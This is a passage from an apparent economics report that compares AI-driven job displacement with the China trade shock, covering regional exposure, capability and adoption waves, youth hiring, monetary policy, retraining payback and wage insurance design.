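The tellers show that the first effects of exposure can mislead, because an occupation can survive one round of automation, and even grow, before a later one shrinks it. The taxi drivers show that workers can lose much of the value of their skills without any layoffs. Exposure can also hurt people who are already out of work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, attributes the larger rise in unemployment in AI-exposed occupations to slower job finding, not to more people losing or leaving jobs.

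### How firms experience the two shocks

Autor told Frueh, in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, that the most important similarity between AI and the China shock is speed. Medical transcription has nearly disappeared as an occupation, he said, and translation has changed very quickly. He also sees three differences:

- **Geography.** The China shock hit places that made textiles, clothing and furniture. The United States has lost millions of clerical jobs over several decades, but there was no "clerical capital" to lose them all.
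- **Tasks, not industries.** Chinese competition wiped out whole industries in some places. AI will mostly change particular occupations and tasks.
- **Productivity.** Most American manufacturers experienced Chinese competition as pure loss, because prices fell below their costs. Many firms will experience AI as a way to produce more with less.

The second difference should help displaced workers, because an employer that survives can move people into other roles, while a bankrupt furniture factory cannot. When German manufacturers installed robots, many of their workers changed jobs within the same firm, and the losses fell mainly on young people who would otherwise have been hired.

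The third difference, that AI can raise firms' productivity, is less reassuring. Autor told Gardels in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'* that higher productivity isn't necessarily good for workers, since firms may need fewer of them. Firms also have less reason to slow the shock. A furniture maker losing sales to imports wanted to reduce them, as its employees did, but a firm that profits from AI has an incentive to adopt it quickly. The models in which firms automate too fast assume this kind of firm.

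Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, thinks AI's likeness to the China shock is good news. He argues (Apollo, 2026) that national unemployment stayed low after 2001 because services, exports and new businesses offset much of the damage, and that AI will likewise create more jobs than it destroys. He adds that half of American job growth since 1980 came in occupations that did not exist then. Rogelberg (2026) reports two more of his examples in *'The gains will be substantial'*. Real manufacturing output rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024, partly because of cheaper Chinese parts, and the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade although AI now does some of their work.

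Slok is right that a shock can destroy many jobs without reducing the national total for long, and even the places most exposed to Chinese imports eventually had as many jobs as before. But his evidence is about totals, which don't show what happened to the former factory workers. The growth of new occupations doesn't show that those workers recovered either because, as Autor told Frueh, the people who take new kinds of work are usually not the people who lost the old kind.

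The two economists therefore disagree less than it seems. Autor doesn't expect AI to repeat the China shock. He worries that displaced workers will move to jobs that pay less because their expertise has lost its market value, not that there will be too few jobs.

### Could losses cluster in knowledge cities?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expects AI to create a "wired belt" of struggling technology and university cities, much like the Rust Belt. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from his research center, Digital Planet, includes an index of the places most at risk. It projects that AI will displace 9.3 million of the 151 million jobs it covers within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million.

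San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has the highest share of jobs at risk (9.9%) of any metropolitan area, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Durham, Boulder, Ann Arbor and other university towns also rank high. In *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026), Chakravorti says that 14 knowledge-driven metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of more traditional manufacturing areas. That comparison may count total jobs, in which case it partly reflects the size of cities such as New York.

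The index shows much less geographic clustering than the China shock. The national average is about 6.2% of jobs, and even San Jose's rate is only 1.6 times the average, compared with 5.8 times for the zones most exposed to Chinese imports. The 1.6 ratio is somewhat higher than EIG's 1.2, probably because the index gives more weight to occupations where AI use is already heaviest, such as programming and writing.

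The projected total deserves more doubt than the ranking of cities. The Digital Planet researchers start from records of how people use the AI assistants Claude and Microsoft Copilot. They assume that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated and place every task on the same S-shaped adoption curve. They then move all tasks along it by the same amount, enough to take a task from 1% automated to 60%, or from 10% to 94%. Nothing in the method fixes how many years this step takes, although the headline gives two to five.

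Finally, the researchers convert lost tasks into lost jobs using the statistical relationship between tasks and employment in recent decades, without counting any jobs that AI creates. A smaller step along the curve would give a much smaller total job loss, but programmers and analysts would still work mostly in the same cities.

If AI displaces jobs in waves, the losses could be more clustered than either map suggests, because EIG and Digital Planet both add up AI's effects across all occupations. A shock that looks evenly spread over 15 years could still arrive as a series of local ones. For example, if AI displaced programmers first, then financial analysts, then office administrators, the first wave would fall heavily on San Jose and Seattle, the second would fall heavily on New York, and the third would reach almost everywhere.

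### What earlier digital technology did

Earlier digital technology can be used to test whether a technology shock behaves like a trade shock. Barreto and colleagues reused their method for studying imports, but replaced import growth with the number of patents worldwide in 40 digital technologies between 2012 and 2021. They matched the patents to industries by comparing the wording of their descriptions, then weighted the patent counts by each region's industry mix.

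One standard deviation more exposure to AI raised a region's employment between 2012 and 2017 by 0.4% of its initial working-age population in the United States, in Germany and across 12 European countries combined. In Canada the gain was 2.0%. Most of the new jobs were in business services and non-routine occupations. By contrast, regions exposed to imports in the United States and Western Europe generally lost jobs for years before they recovered, and those in Canada had not recovered by 2018.

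By contrast, exposure to technologies aimed at routine manual work reduced routine manual jobs in the exposed regions, again except in Germany. The whole decline came from people leaving employment. The growth elsewhere came mostly from people who had not been working, especially those leaving education. Moves between regions mattered even less than in the trade shock.

Technology thus affected regions differently from trade but affected people in similar ways. Regional job gains concealed losses among workers who did not get the new jobs, and in both cases much of the adjustment happened across generations. Forecasters who treat AI as just another trade shock would probably be too pessimistic about regional job totals, but they would miss the workers who left if they looked only at those totals.

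The results are a weak guide to AI's effect on office work. They cover years only up to 2017, and a patent count may partly reflect the boom in the technology industry. The business services that gained jobs then are also among the industries that Digital Planet now considers most at risk, including information, finance and professional services.

American evidence on robots is also less encouraging. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that commuting zones more exposed to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 had lower employment and wages, with little compensating growth in services.

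### Does it help if the losses are spread out?

Spreading out the losses from a single wave should help a great deal. A large layoff in a small town also takes customers from its shops and restaurants, which then cut jobs too. EIG notes that American employers eliminate about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures even outside recessions, and that most workers find new ones. Digital Planet's projection amounts to between 1.9 and 4.7 million lost jobs a year, which would add 6% to 16% to that number.

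The China shock eliminated roughly a million jobs over seven years, adding only about 0.5% to ordinary layoffs, but it did lasting damage because those jobs were so geographically concentrated. AI could eliminate many times more jobs and still do less harm to any one town. But comparing AI's job losses with ordinary layoffs understates the harm. When one accounting firm closes, its bookkeepers can usually apply to another. If every accounting firm needs fewer bookkeepers, moving to another firm or city doesn't help much.

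The geographic spread of AI job losses also makes moving less useful as a way to adjust. Most factory workers stayed in the places exposed to Chinese imports, so job growth elsewhere did little for them. College graduates left in greater numbers, and they make up most of the workers exposed to AI. If their occupations are shrinking everywhere, they lose much of the benefit of moving. Displaced workers can also switch industries. Health care, which along with education grew most in American factory regions, has only 3.6% of its jobs at risk in Digital Planet's projection. It could probably still absorb people, though mostly not at a programmer's salary.

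A second wave would make this worse if it hit the occupations that workers had moved into after the first. Digital Planet lists 33 "tipping point" occupations, with 4.9 million workers, in which projected losses are below 10% if firms adopt AI slowly and above 40% if they adopt it quickly. Someone choosing one of these occupations as a new career could not tell whether it was safe.

### Does education still protect workers?

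EIG's main reason for optimism is that educated and well-paid people have coped better with past shocks. The best-paid factory workers lost little from Chinese competition, and a similar pattern appeared in the Great Recession and in the decline of coal mining. EIG suggests that educated people are more willing to move and have skills that other employers can use.

In those episodes, though, a degree kept its value. A laid-off manager or engineer from a furniture company could sell much the same skills to a hospital or a bank. AI may lower the value of the skills themselves. The savings, contacts and practice in learning that people gain from education should still help them, but their specific knowledge might not, as Danish textile workers with manufacturing qualifications found when their industry shrank.

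Educated workers also have more pay to lose. Digital Planet classes 38% of American workers as safe from AI, but their jobs are the lowest-paid. Autor observes that most people can learn jobs such as cleaning, security or food service quickly, so the pay stays low. Former office workers who took these jobs would increase competition for them, which could hold down the pay of people who were never exposed to AI.

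Education is therefore likely to protect people well in a first wave that affects only some white-collar occupations. Its value in later waves depends on how many occupations still reward a degree. There could be plenty if AI mostly helps skilled workers do more, as it may in nursing or the building trades. None of the past shocks EIG cites reduced demand for educated work in general, so they don't show how well education would protect people if that happened.

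### Can the Federal Reserve offset a broad shock?

EIG argues that a larger and more widespread shock would make monetary policy more effective. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole country, so it could do little for a town losing furniture jobs while the rest of the economy was growing. If AI displaced workers everywhere at once and spending fell nationally, lower rates could support demand.

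Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook is less confident. In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), she warns that if AI raises productivity and unemployment together, high unemployment may not mean that demand is weak. Cutting interest rates could then raise inflation without putting many people back to work. She thinks education and workforce programs may deal with the problem better. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described a similar possibility in November 2026. One of his three illustrative scenarios combines unusually strong growth with unemployment above the level consistent with full employment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

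Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of job loss. Lower interest rates can save the job of a waiter whose customers have stopped eating out, but they do less for a bookkeeper replaced by software. They may encourage builders to hire, but if the bookkeeper can't do construction work, builders will compete for the same carpenters and push up wages and prices.

Repeated waves would make the central bank's task harder, because after each one it would have to judge how much unemployment came from weak spending and how much from people still retraining after the previous wave. If the waves hit different occupations in different cities, a single national interest rate would again suit each city poorly. Monetary policy could still limit the damage that spreads from displaced workers to everyone else, and this would matter more in a broader shock.

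EIG considers a very large and sudden shock unlikely, because AI on that scale needs data centers that take years to build and the price of computing equipment is rising at the fastest rate since 1959. These constraints should slow adoption, which would spread the displacement over more years but not necessarily prevent it. EIG concedes that if AI did upend the labor market overnight, comparisons with the China shock would be pointless.

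## Is AI displacement arriving in waves?

AI displacement is not yet arriving in waves across the economy as a whole. AI has improved at office work fairly steadily, and firms have adopted it steadily too. The layoffs that companies attribute to AI do come in bursts, with almost 39,000 announced in May 2026 and about 1,300 in October, but they are small compared with ordinary job turnover. The change is clearer in hiring, where employers are taking on fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Weak hiring could matter a great deal if displacement comes in repeated waves, because the places hit by Chinese imports recovered their number of jobs largely through young people starting work.

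### Capability: rising tide or crashing waves?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, AI gets better at most tasks at the same time. A crashing wave is more likely to catch workers by surprise, whereas a rising tide gives them some warning but leaves them fewer safe occupations to move to.

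Most of the researchers were at MIT's FutureTech group. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations, keeping only those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They tested 41 models on about 12,000 examples, and people experienced in the work gave more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

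The models succeeded 60% of the time, and 27% of their answers were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had found a much steeper decline on research and software tasks. At METR's rate of decline, making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

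Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is advancing as a rising tide, but a rising tide can still bring many tasks within reach at nearly the same time. In their data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or grows tenfold in about nine months, so a one-hour task and a ten-hour task would reach the same success rate only about nine months apart. With METR's steeper slope and the same rate of improvement, the gap would be about three years, and workers would see something more like separate waves.

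The study is a poor guide to which occupations AI will displace first. The models succeeded on 64% of office support tasks and 56% of computing tasks, so by a rough calculation computing is about a year behind. Yet technology companies have announced more job cuts in 2026 than any other industry, and several of them cited AI. One reason for the mismatch is that the study tested only answers of at most 700 words, with all the information supplied, while programmers now use agents that edit files and run code.

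OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures such agents at work in the company's own laboratory. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

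Success rose by almost the same number of points in both groups, which fits a rising tide. But the rise took seven months, while the models in the MIT study improved by only 8 to 10 points a year. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves AI models to users. Any waves of capability probably follow the type of work more than the length of tasks.

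Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will succeed at 88–97% of the tasks they studied. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. OpenAI's figures suggest it may not be an upper bound for software and research, though an AI company has unusually skilled users and a strong incentive to make its agents work.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

An AI model that can do a task can displace workers only after employers start using it. A quarter of US workplaces now use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

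Earlier readings of the survey allow a rough estimate of the pace of adoption. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the share rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. On an older, narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. If adoption follows an S-curve and every firm eventually uses AI, both increases imply that adoption takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. In Levy Yeyati's queue model, the slow transition takes 14.6 years and the fast one takes 4.4.

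This estimate counts a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its call center. It also averages over large and small workplaces. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

### How steady progress can produce sudden layoffs

Suppose an insurer has 200 claims clerks who cost $70,000 a year each, and AI becomes able to take over another 5% of their original work every year. The insurer could cut ten jobs each year, and each cut would save $700,000 a year. But every reorganization costs $1.5 million in software, new procedures and severance pay, and managers approve one only if it pays for itself within a year. So they wait until the third year, when they can cut 30 jobs and save $2.1 million a year. The AI improved by the same amount each year,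 but the clerks saw no layoffs for two years, and then 15% of them lost their jobs.

Job losses come in a wave only when many firms cut jobs at about the same time. If insurers reorganize in different years, losses across the industry will look smooth. For a wave to form, something like a new software product, pressure from competitors or a recession has to lead them to reorganize together.

The best evidence that automation displaces workers in waves comes from recessions. Routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, have shrunk for decades as machines and software improved. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of these job losses came during downturns, and that the jobs did not come back in the recoveries.

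Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found a similar pattern in online job postings in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). Employers in the metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Employers that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment, which suggests that they were changing how they worked, and not just being choosy while many people were looking for jobs.

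Reorganizing costs a firm less in a downturn, because retraining staff and replacing software interrupt fewer profitable sales than they would in a good year.

Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan point out that middle-skill workers are concentrated in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing, so they would lose more jobs in recessions even without automation. This weakens the evidence from routine jobs in general that automation displaces workers mainly in recessions. It matters less for Hershbein and Kahn's results, which were strongest in routine office occupations, the closest historical parallel to the work AI now affects.

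Generative AI hasn't yet been through a recession. US unemployment has been below 5% since September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the older pattern holds, the next recession could bring several years' worth of AI displacement at once, when other laid-off workers are also looking for jobs.

### Layoffs and hiring in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

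Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg notes that the count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs companies don't refill when people leave. It can also be too high, since a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In June, Goldman separately estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

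Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps its own monthly count of announced job cuts. The table combines figures from Lichtenberg and from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026).

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

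The announcements are clearly bunched, with two months accounting for 42% of the year's total. The jobs themselves may disappear more gradually. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Announced cuts of all kinds were also 41% lower than in the first 11 months of 2025.

The annual total is close to the yearly job losses from the China trade shock. If Chinese imports eliminated about one million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, the average was roughly 143,000 a year. The comparison is loose, because the AI figure counts announced cuts, while the trade figure estimates all jobs lost to imports, announced or not. The AI cuts are also spread across many more places, and they are less than 0.5% of the roughly 30 million jobs that American employers eliminate in an ordinary year.

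The cuts seem to be moving between industries. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that consumer goods companies and insurers, as well as technology firms, cited AI for layoffs in November. An October Goldman memo described AI's effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). This is the closest thing so far to a second wave, but one month of announcements is weak evidence of one.

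### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement through June 2026. But among people aged 22–25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. By the same measure, the gap for young workers was about 15% in July 2025, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

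The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers laid off. If both groups started with 100 young workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group with about 89. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their own work.

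Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

Other studies of young people partly disagree:

- **Graduates' first jobs.** *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries.
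- **Graduates' unemployment.** Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in summer 2026. That was still true when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation and average graduate pay both fall, but the graduate isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, most of whom didn't study the most exposed subjects.

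### Interest rates or AI?

The main rival explanation is that employers cut back on hiring because borrowing became more expensive. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, object to the timing in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The gap it reports opened in November 2022, immediately after ChatGPT's release, and almost half of the change had happened by June 2023. Few employers could have reorganized around AI that quickly. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of firms were using it to produce goods or services.

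They point instead to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which totaled more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a web version of their argument, shows that postings for junior and senior jobs fell in parallel from spring 2022. They don't rule out later effects from AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes them calling the challenges facing young white-collar workers "palpable and distressing".

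Google employs the authors and sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing argument can be checked against public data. Swedish evidence supports part of it. Sweden's central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and ProMarket attributes the overall fall in Swedish job postings to monetary policy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect hiring in general but don't explain why young workers in exposed occupations did worse than others. With their fullest set of controls, however, the decline is statistically significant only from 2024. This finding supports much of the timing argument against them, but it also makes their explanation more plausible, because AI was much more capable and more widely used by then.

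Interest rates probably explain much of the early decline. They explain the later decline less well, since the gap grew by about 4 points in the year to June 2026, long after the Federal Reserve had stopped raising rates.

### Why job losses can show up before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang compare two uses of the same AI. A software company that already has customers can use it to answer support requests and needs fewer staff almost at once. An entrepreneur can use it to write a new product quickly, but still has to test the product, find customers and win approvals before hiring anyone. The lost jobs therefore appear in payroll records years before the new ones.

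The computing era followed this order. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms created an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of about 1 million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms were already falling behind by 1982, and new firms seem to have made up some of the difference later. The estimates are precise for the early losses but not for the later gains.

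They also built a model in which AI makes computing 50% more efficient for business tasks and makes new products easier to start. The model's result depends on how quickly the improvement arrives.

| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6%, immediately | About 3 years |
| Spread over seven years | 0.2%, after nearly 4 years | About 7 years |

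American payrolls show no sudden fall of 4.6%, so the gradual case fits better, though its fall of 0.2% would be too small to detect. Through early 2026, employment at existing workplaces had fallen only slightly more in more exposed industries than in less exposed ones, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Esposito and Zhang say their model predicts this result, but that it would also be expected if AI had no effect on payrolls. The early signs of job creation come from business formation, which other studies estimate has risen 10–20% in industries where AI helps most with starting a firm.

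The model covers only one improvement. If a second gradual improvement began four years after the first, and their effects simply added up, total hours would never fall by more than about 0.5%. Even overlapping waves could therefore fail to show up in national statistics. This result is of little use for judging how individuals would fare, because everyone in the model belongs to one household that shares its income.

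### Could weak entry-level hiring block the recovery?

Job counts in the trade-hit zones recovered through new entrants, a process called generational adjustment. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of new entrants, it could weaken this kind of recovery.

The trade evidence itself is a reason for caution about this argument. There too, more than half of the decline in factory jobs came from factories hiring fewer young people. Weak entry-level hiring was the normal first stage of adjustment in a shrinking line of work, and the zones recovered because young people later found work in other industries. The 19% gap therefore looks much like the early years of the China shock. A fall in young people's chances of finding any job would block a similar recovery.

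There are signs of such a fall, though not clearly because of AI. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the labor force into a job, and less because of layoffs. The same flow rebuilt employment in the trade-hit zones. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) reports that the employment rate of young adults has dropped relative to that of mid-career people since April 2023, and attributes this to a market in which firms hire and fire little. In Canada, weak hiring accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment, according to *The Weakest Link*.

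In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, economists at the St. Louis Fed attribute most of the decline to the business cycle and a meaningful part to growing demand for AI skills, which raises the requirements for a first job.

A rough calculation shows how much weaker entry would have to be. By 2019, one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports had added 2.1 jobs per 100 working-age adults, and young people starting work outside manufacturing had contributed 2.4. The table shows what happens when only the contribution from these young entrants shrinks.

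| Reduction in young people's contribution | Change in total jobs per 100 working-age adults |
|---|---|
| None (the trade estimate) | +2.1 |
| 19% | +1.6 |
| 50% | +0.9 |
| 87% | 0 |

A shortfall of 19% across every industry would have slowed the recovery without preventing it. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It relies on a very uncertain estimate of young people's contribution, and it assumes that immigrants keep arriving and finding work, which depends on both policy and employers.

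AI currently threatens fewer jobs in the local services that did most of the hiring in the trade-hit zones. But college graduates got nearly all of the net job growth there, and among first jobs, AI seems to affect theirs most. The more likely result is therefore a recovery in which young people still find work, but fewer start in the occupations that lead to good pay.

Weak hiring also hurts older people who lose their jobs, because they need a new employer to hire them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Experienced workers look safe in the payroll data partly because so many have kept their jobs. If a second wave reached them, they would compete in the same slow market as the graduates.

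Waves that come close together could harm the same young people twice. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close. The most exposed American graduates now start 13% behind. Nobody knows whether their losses will fade at the same speed, since a recession ends whereas AI may keep improving. If they do, a graduate of 2026 would still be catching up in the early 2030s and would face any second wave then with less experience than earlier graduates had at the same age.

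## Which kinds of assistance would hold up under repeated waves?

Help that reaches every laid-off worker, whatever caused the layoff, should hold up best under repeated waves, as long as the staff who run it stay in place between waves. Wage insurance would hold up better if it measured a worker's loss against many years of earnings rather than only the last job. Retraining is riskier, because the new skill has to stay in demand for roughly one and a half to four years after the course ends for the training to repay its cost. No government has run these programs through a series of technology shocks, so these judgments rest on evidence from single shocks and on worked examples.

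### How long a new skill has to last

Retraining pays off financially only if the new job lasts long enough for the worker to recover the lost pay and course fees. Hyman estimates that workers approved for TAA earned about $10,800 less than others during the first two years and $58,700 more over the next nine, an average gain of about $6,500 a year. If those gains were spread evenly, a worker would recover the lost pay in 1.7 years. Two years of course fees, at $7,500 a year, would raise the cost to $25,800.

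The table compares steady gains with gains that fade. It leaves out income support, which costs taxpayers money but benefits the worker.

| Yearly gain after training | Years to repay lost pay | Years to repay lost pay and course fees |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman's estimate for each year | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| $6,500 every year | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| $6,500, then falling by 20% a year | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| $6,500, then falling by 30% a year | 1.9 | Never |

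Fading gains hardly change how soon the worker breaks even, but they can determine whether the course was worth the public money. Hyman's figures do better than even gains because they peak early and fall sharply only after year 7. The last column is somewhat pessimistic because it compares fees per trainee with gains averaged over everyone a petition covered. If only half of those people enrolled, even gains would repay both costs in 2.8 years.

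If a second wave destroyed the new job and ended the worker's advantage three years after the petition decision, a worker who had taken a typical TAA course would be $4,400 worse off than someone who had never had TAA. If the wave came after five years, the worker would be $13,500 ahead, and after eight years, $37,100 ahead.

Shorter courses reduce that risk. Workers in states with shorter training gave up about $5,000 and recovered it within six months of finishing, while those in states with longer training gave up about $13,400 and needed 2.2 years. Hyman found that gains faded less in the states with longer training, but that matters only if the next wave is slow to arrive.

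### Why some skills wear out faster

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares the skills listed in American online job ads in 2007 and 2019. In computer and mathematical occupations, 47% of the 2019 ads listed at least one skill that had been rare or absent in 2007, compared with fewer than 20% in education and law.

Their model treats experience as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker's pay in year $t$ is

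$$w\,\bigl(H + (t-1)a\bigr)(1-\Delta)^{t-1}$$

where $w$ is the going rate in the occupation, $H$ is what the worker learned in school, $a$ is what the worker learns each year on the job, and $\Delta$ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose a worker starts with 100 units of skill and learns 5 more each year. If 2% of tasks change each year, the worker is 21% more productive by the tenth year. If 5% change, the worker is 9% less productive than at the start, despite having learned just as much.

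Actual earnings follow the same pattern. College graduates whose majors led to occupations that changed one standard deviation faster earned about 30% more at age 24, but only 20% more at age 50. Without education majors, most of whom become teachers, the advantage fell from 52% at age 24 to 16% at age 50.

A fast-changing occupation can still be a good destination because it paid more at every age, but the first year's salary overstates what a retrained worker can expect later. These findings cover college graduates before generative AI, and Deming and Noray think other factors, such as differences in promotion, explain part of the pattern. TAA trainees mostly took shorter vocational courses, and the evidence on obsolescence for those courses comes from Hyman.

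### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied the main federal training program from 2012 to 2023. They compared trainees, across about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who received only job-search help. Among people from the more AI-exposed half of occupations, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter. The gain was 29% smaller, about $1,040, for trainees aiming for AI-intensive work.

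The revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* adds data for 2024 and finds that the earnings gain for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the new skills last. The data cover only the first three quarters after people leave the program, by the end of which a typical trainee has gained about $4,400. The largest gains also came when employers were unusually short of workers, and hiring has since stalled.

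Repeated waves would threaten the route that worked best, because a second wave could reach the occupations people moved into, or too many people could move into them at once. The trainees came mostly from lower-paid jobs such as customer service, cashiering and clerical work, so the results may not apply to programmers or analysts.

Many of those better-paid workers may need less help at first. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by how well their workers could manage a job change. Of the 34.7 million people in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median scores. These scores measure readiness for a first displacement. A long search can use up savings and contacts, so the same people may be less ready for a second.

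The training programs with the strongest record work with employers to prepare people for specific industries that are hiring locally. Equitable Growth recommends them for workers displaced by AI but warns that they depend on strong demand for labor. Under repeated waves, governments would probably do best to fund short courses tied to current vacancies and let people take another later.

### When pay falls twice

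Wage insurance uses the pay in a worker's last job to measure what the worker has lost. This measure is fair after one layoff but not after several.

Suppose an insurance clerk earning $45,000 loses the job and finds another at $36,000, then loses that one three years later and finds work at $28,800, a 20% pay cut each time. Under TAA's rules, wage insurance pays half the difference between the old salary and the new one for up to two years.

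| Job | Yearly pay | Yearly payment, measured from the last job | Yearly payment, measured from the first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $45,000 | None | None |
| After the first layoff | $36,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| After the second layoff | $28,800 | $3,600 | $8,100 |

The clerk now earns $16,200 less than at the start, but the second payment is smaller than the first because it is based on a loss of only $7,200.

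A reference period longer than the gap between waves would fix this. If the government averaged the last five years of pay, the clerk's reference salary would be $39,600 and the yearly payment $5,400. But if the second layoff came five years after the first, the average would be $36,000 and the payment would again leave out the first loss. Averaging pay from the best three of the last ten years would set the reference salary at $45,000 in both cases.

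The longer reference period would not make the clerk less choosy between two low-paid jobs, because an extra $1,000 in salary would still reduce the payment by $500. It would make either job $4,500 a year more attractive compared with staying unemployed. But the subsidy would also cover jobs paying between $36,000 and $45,000, which the clerk might have taken anyway.

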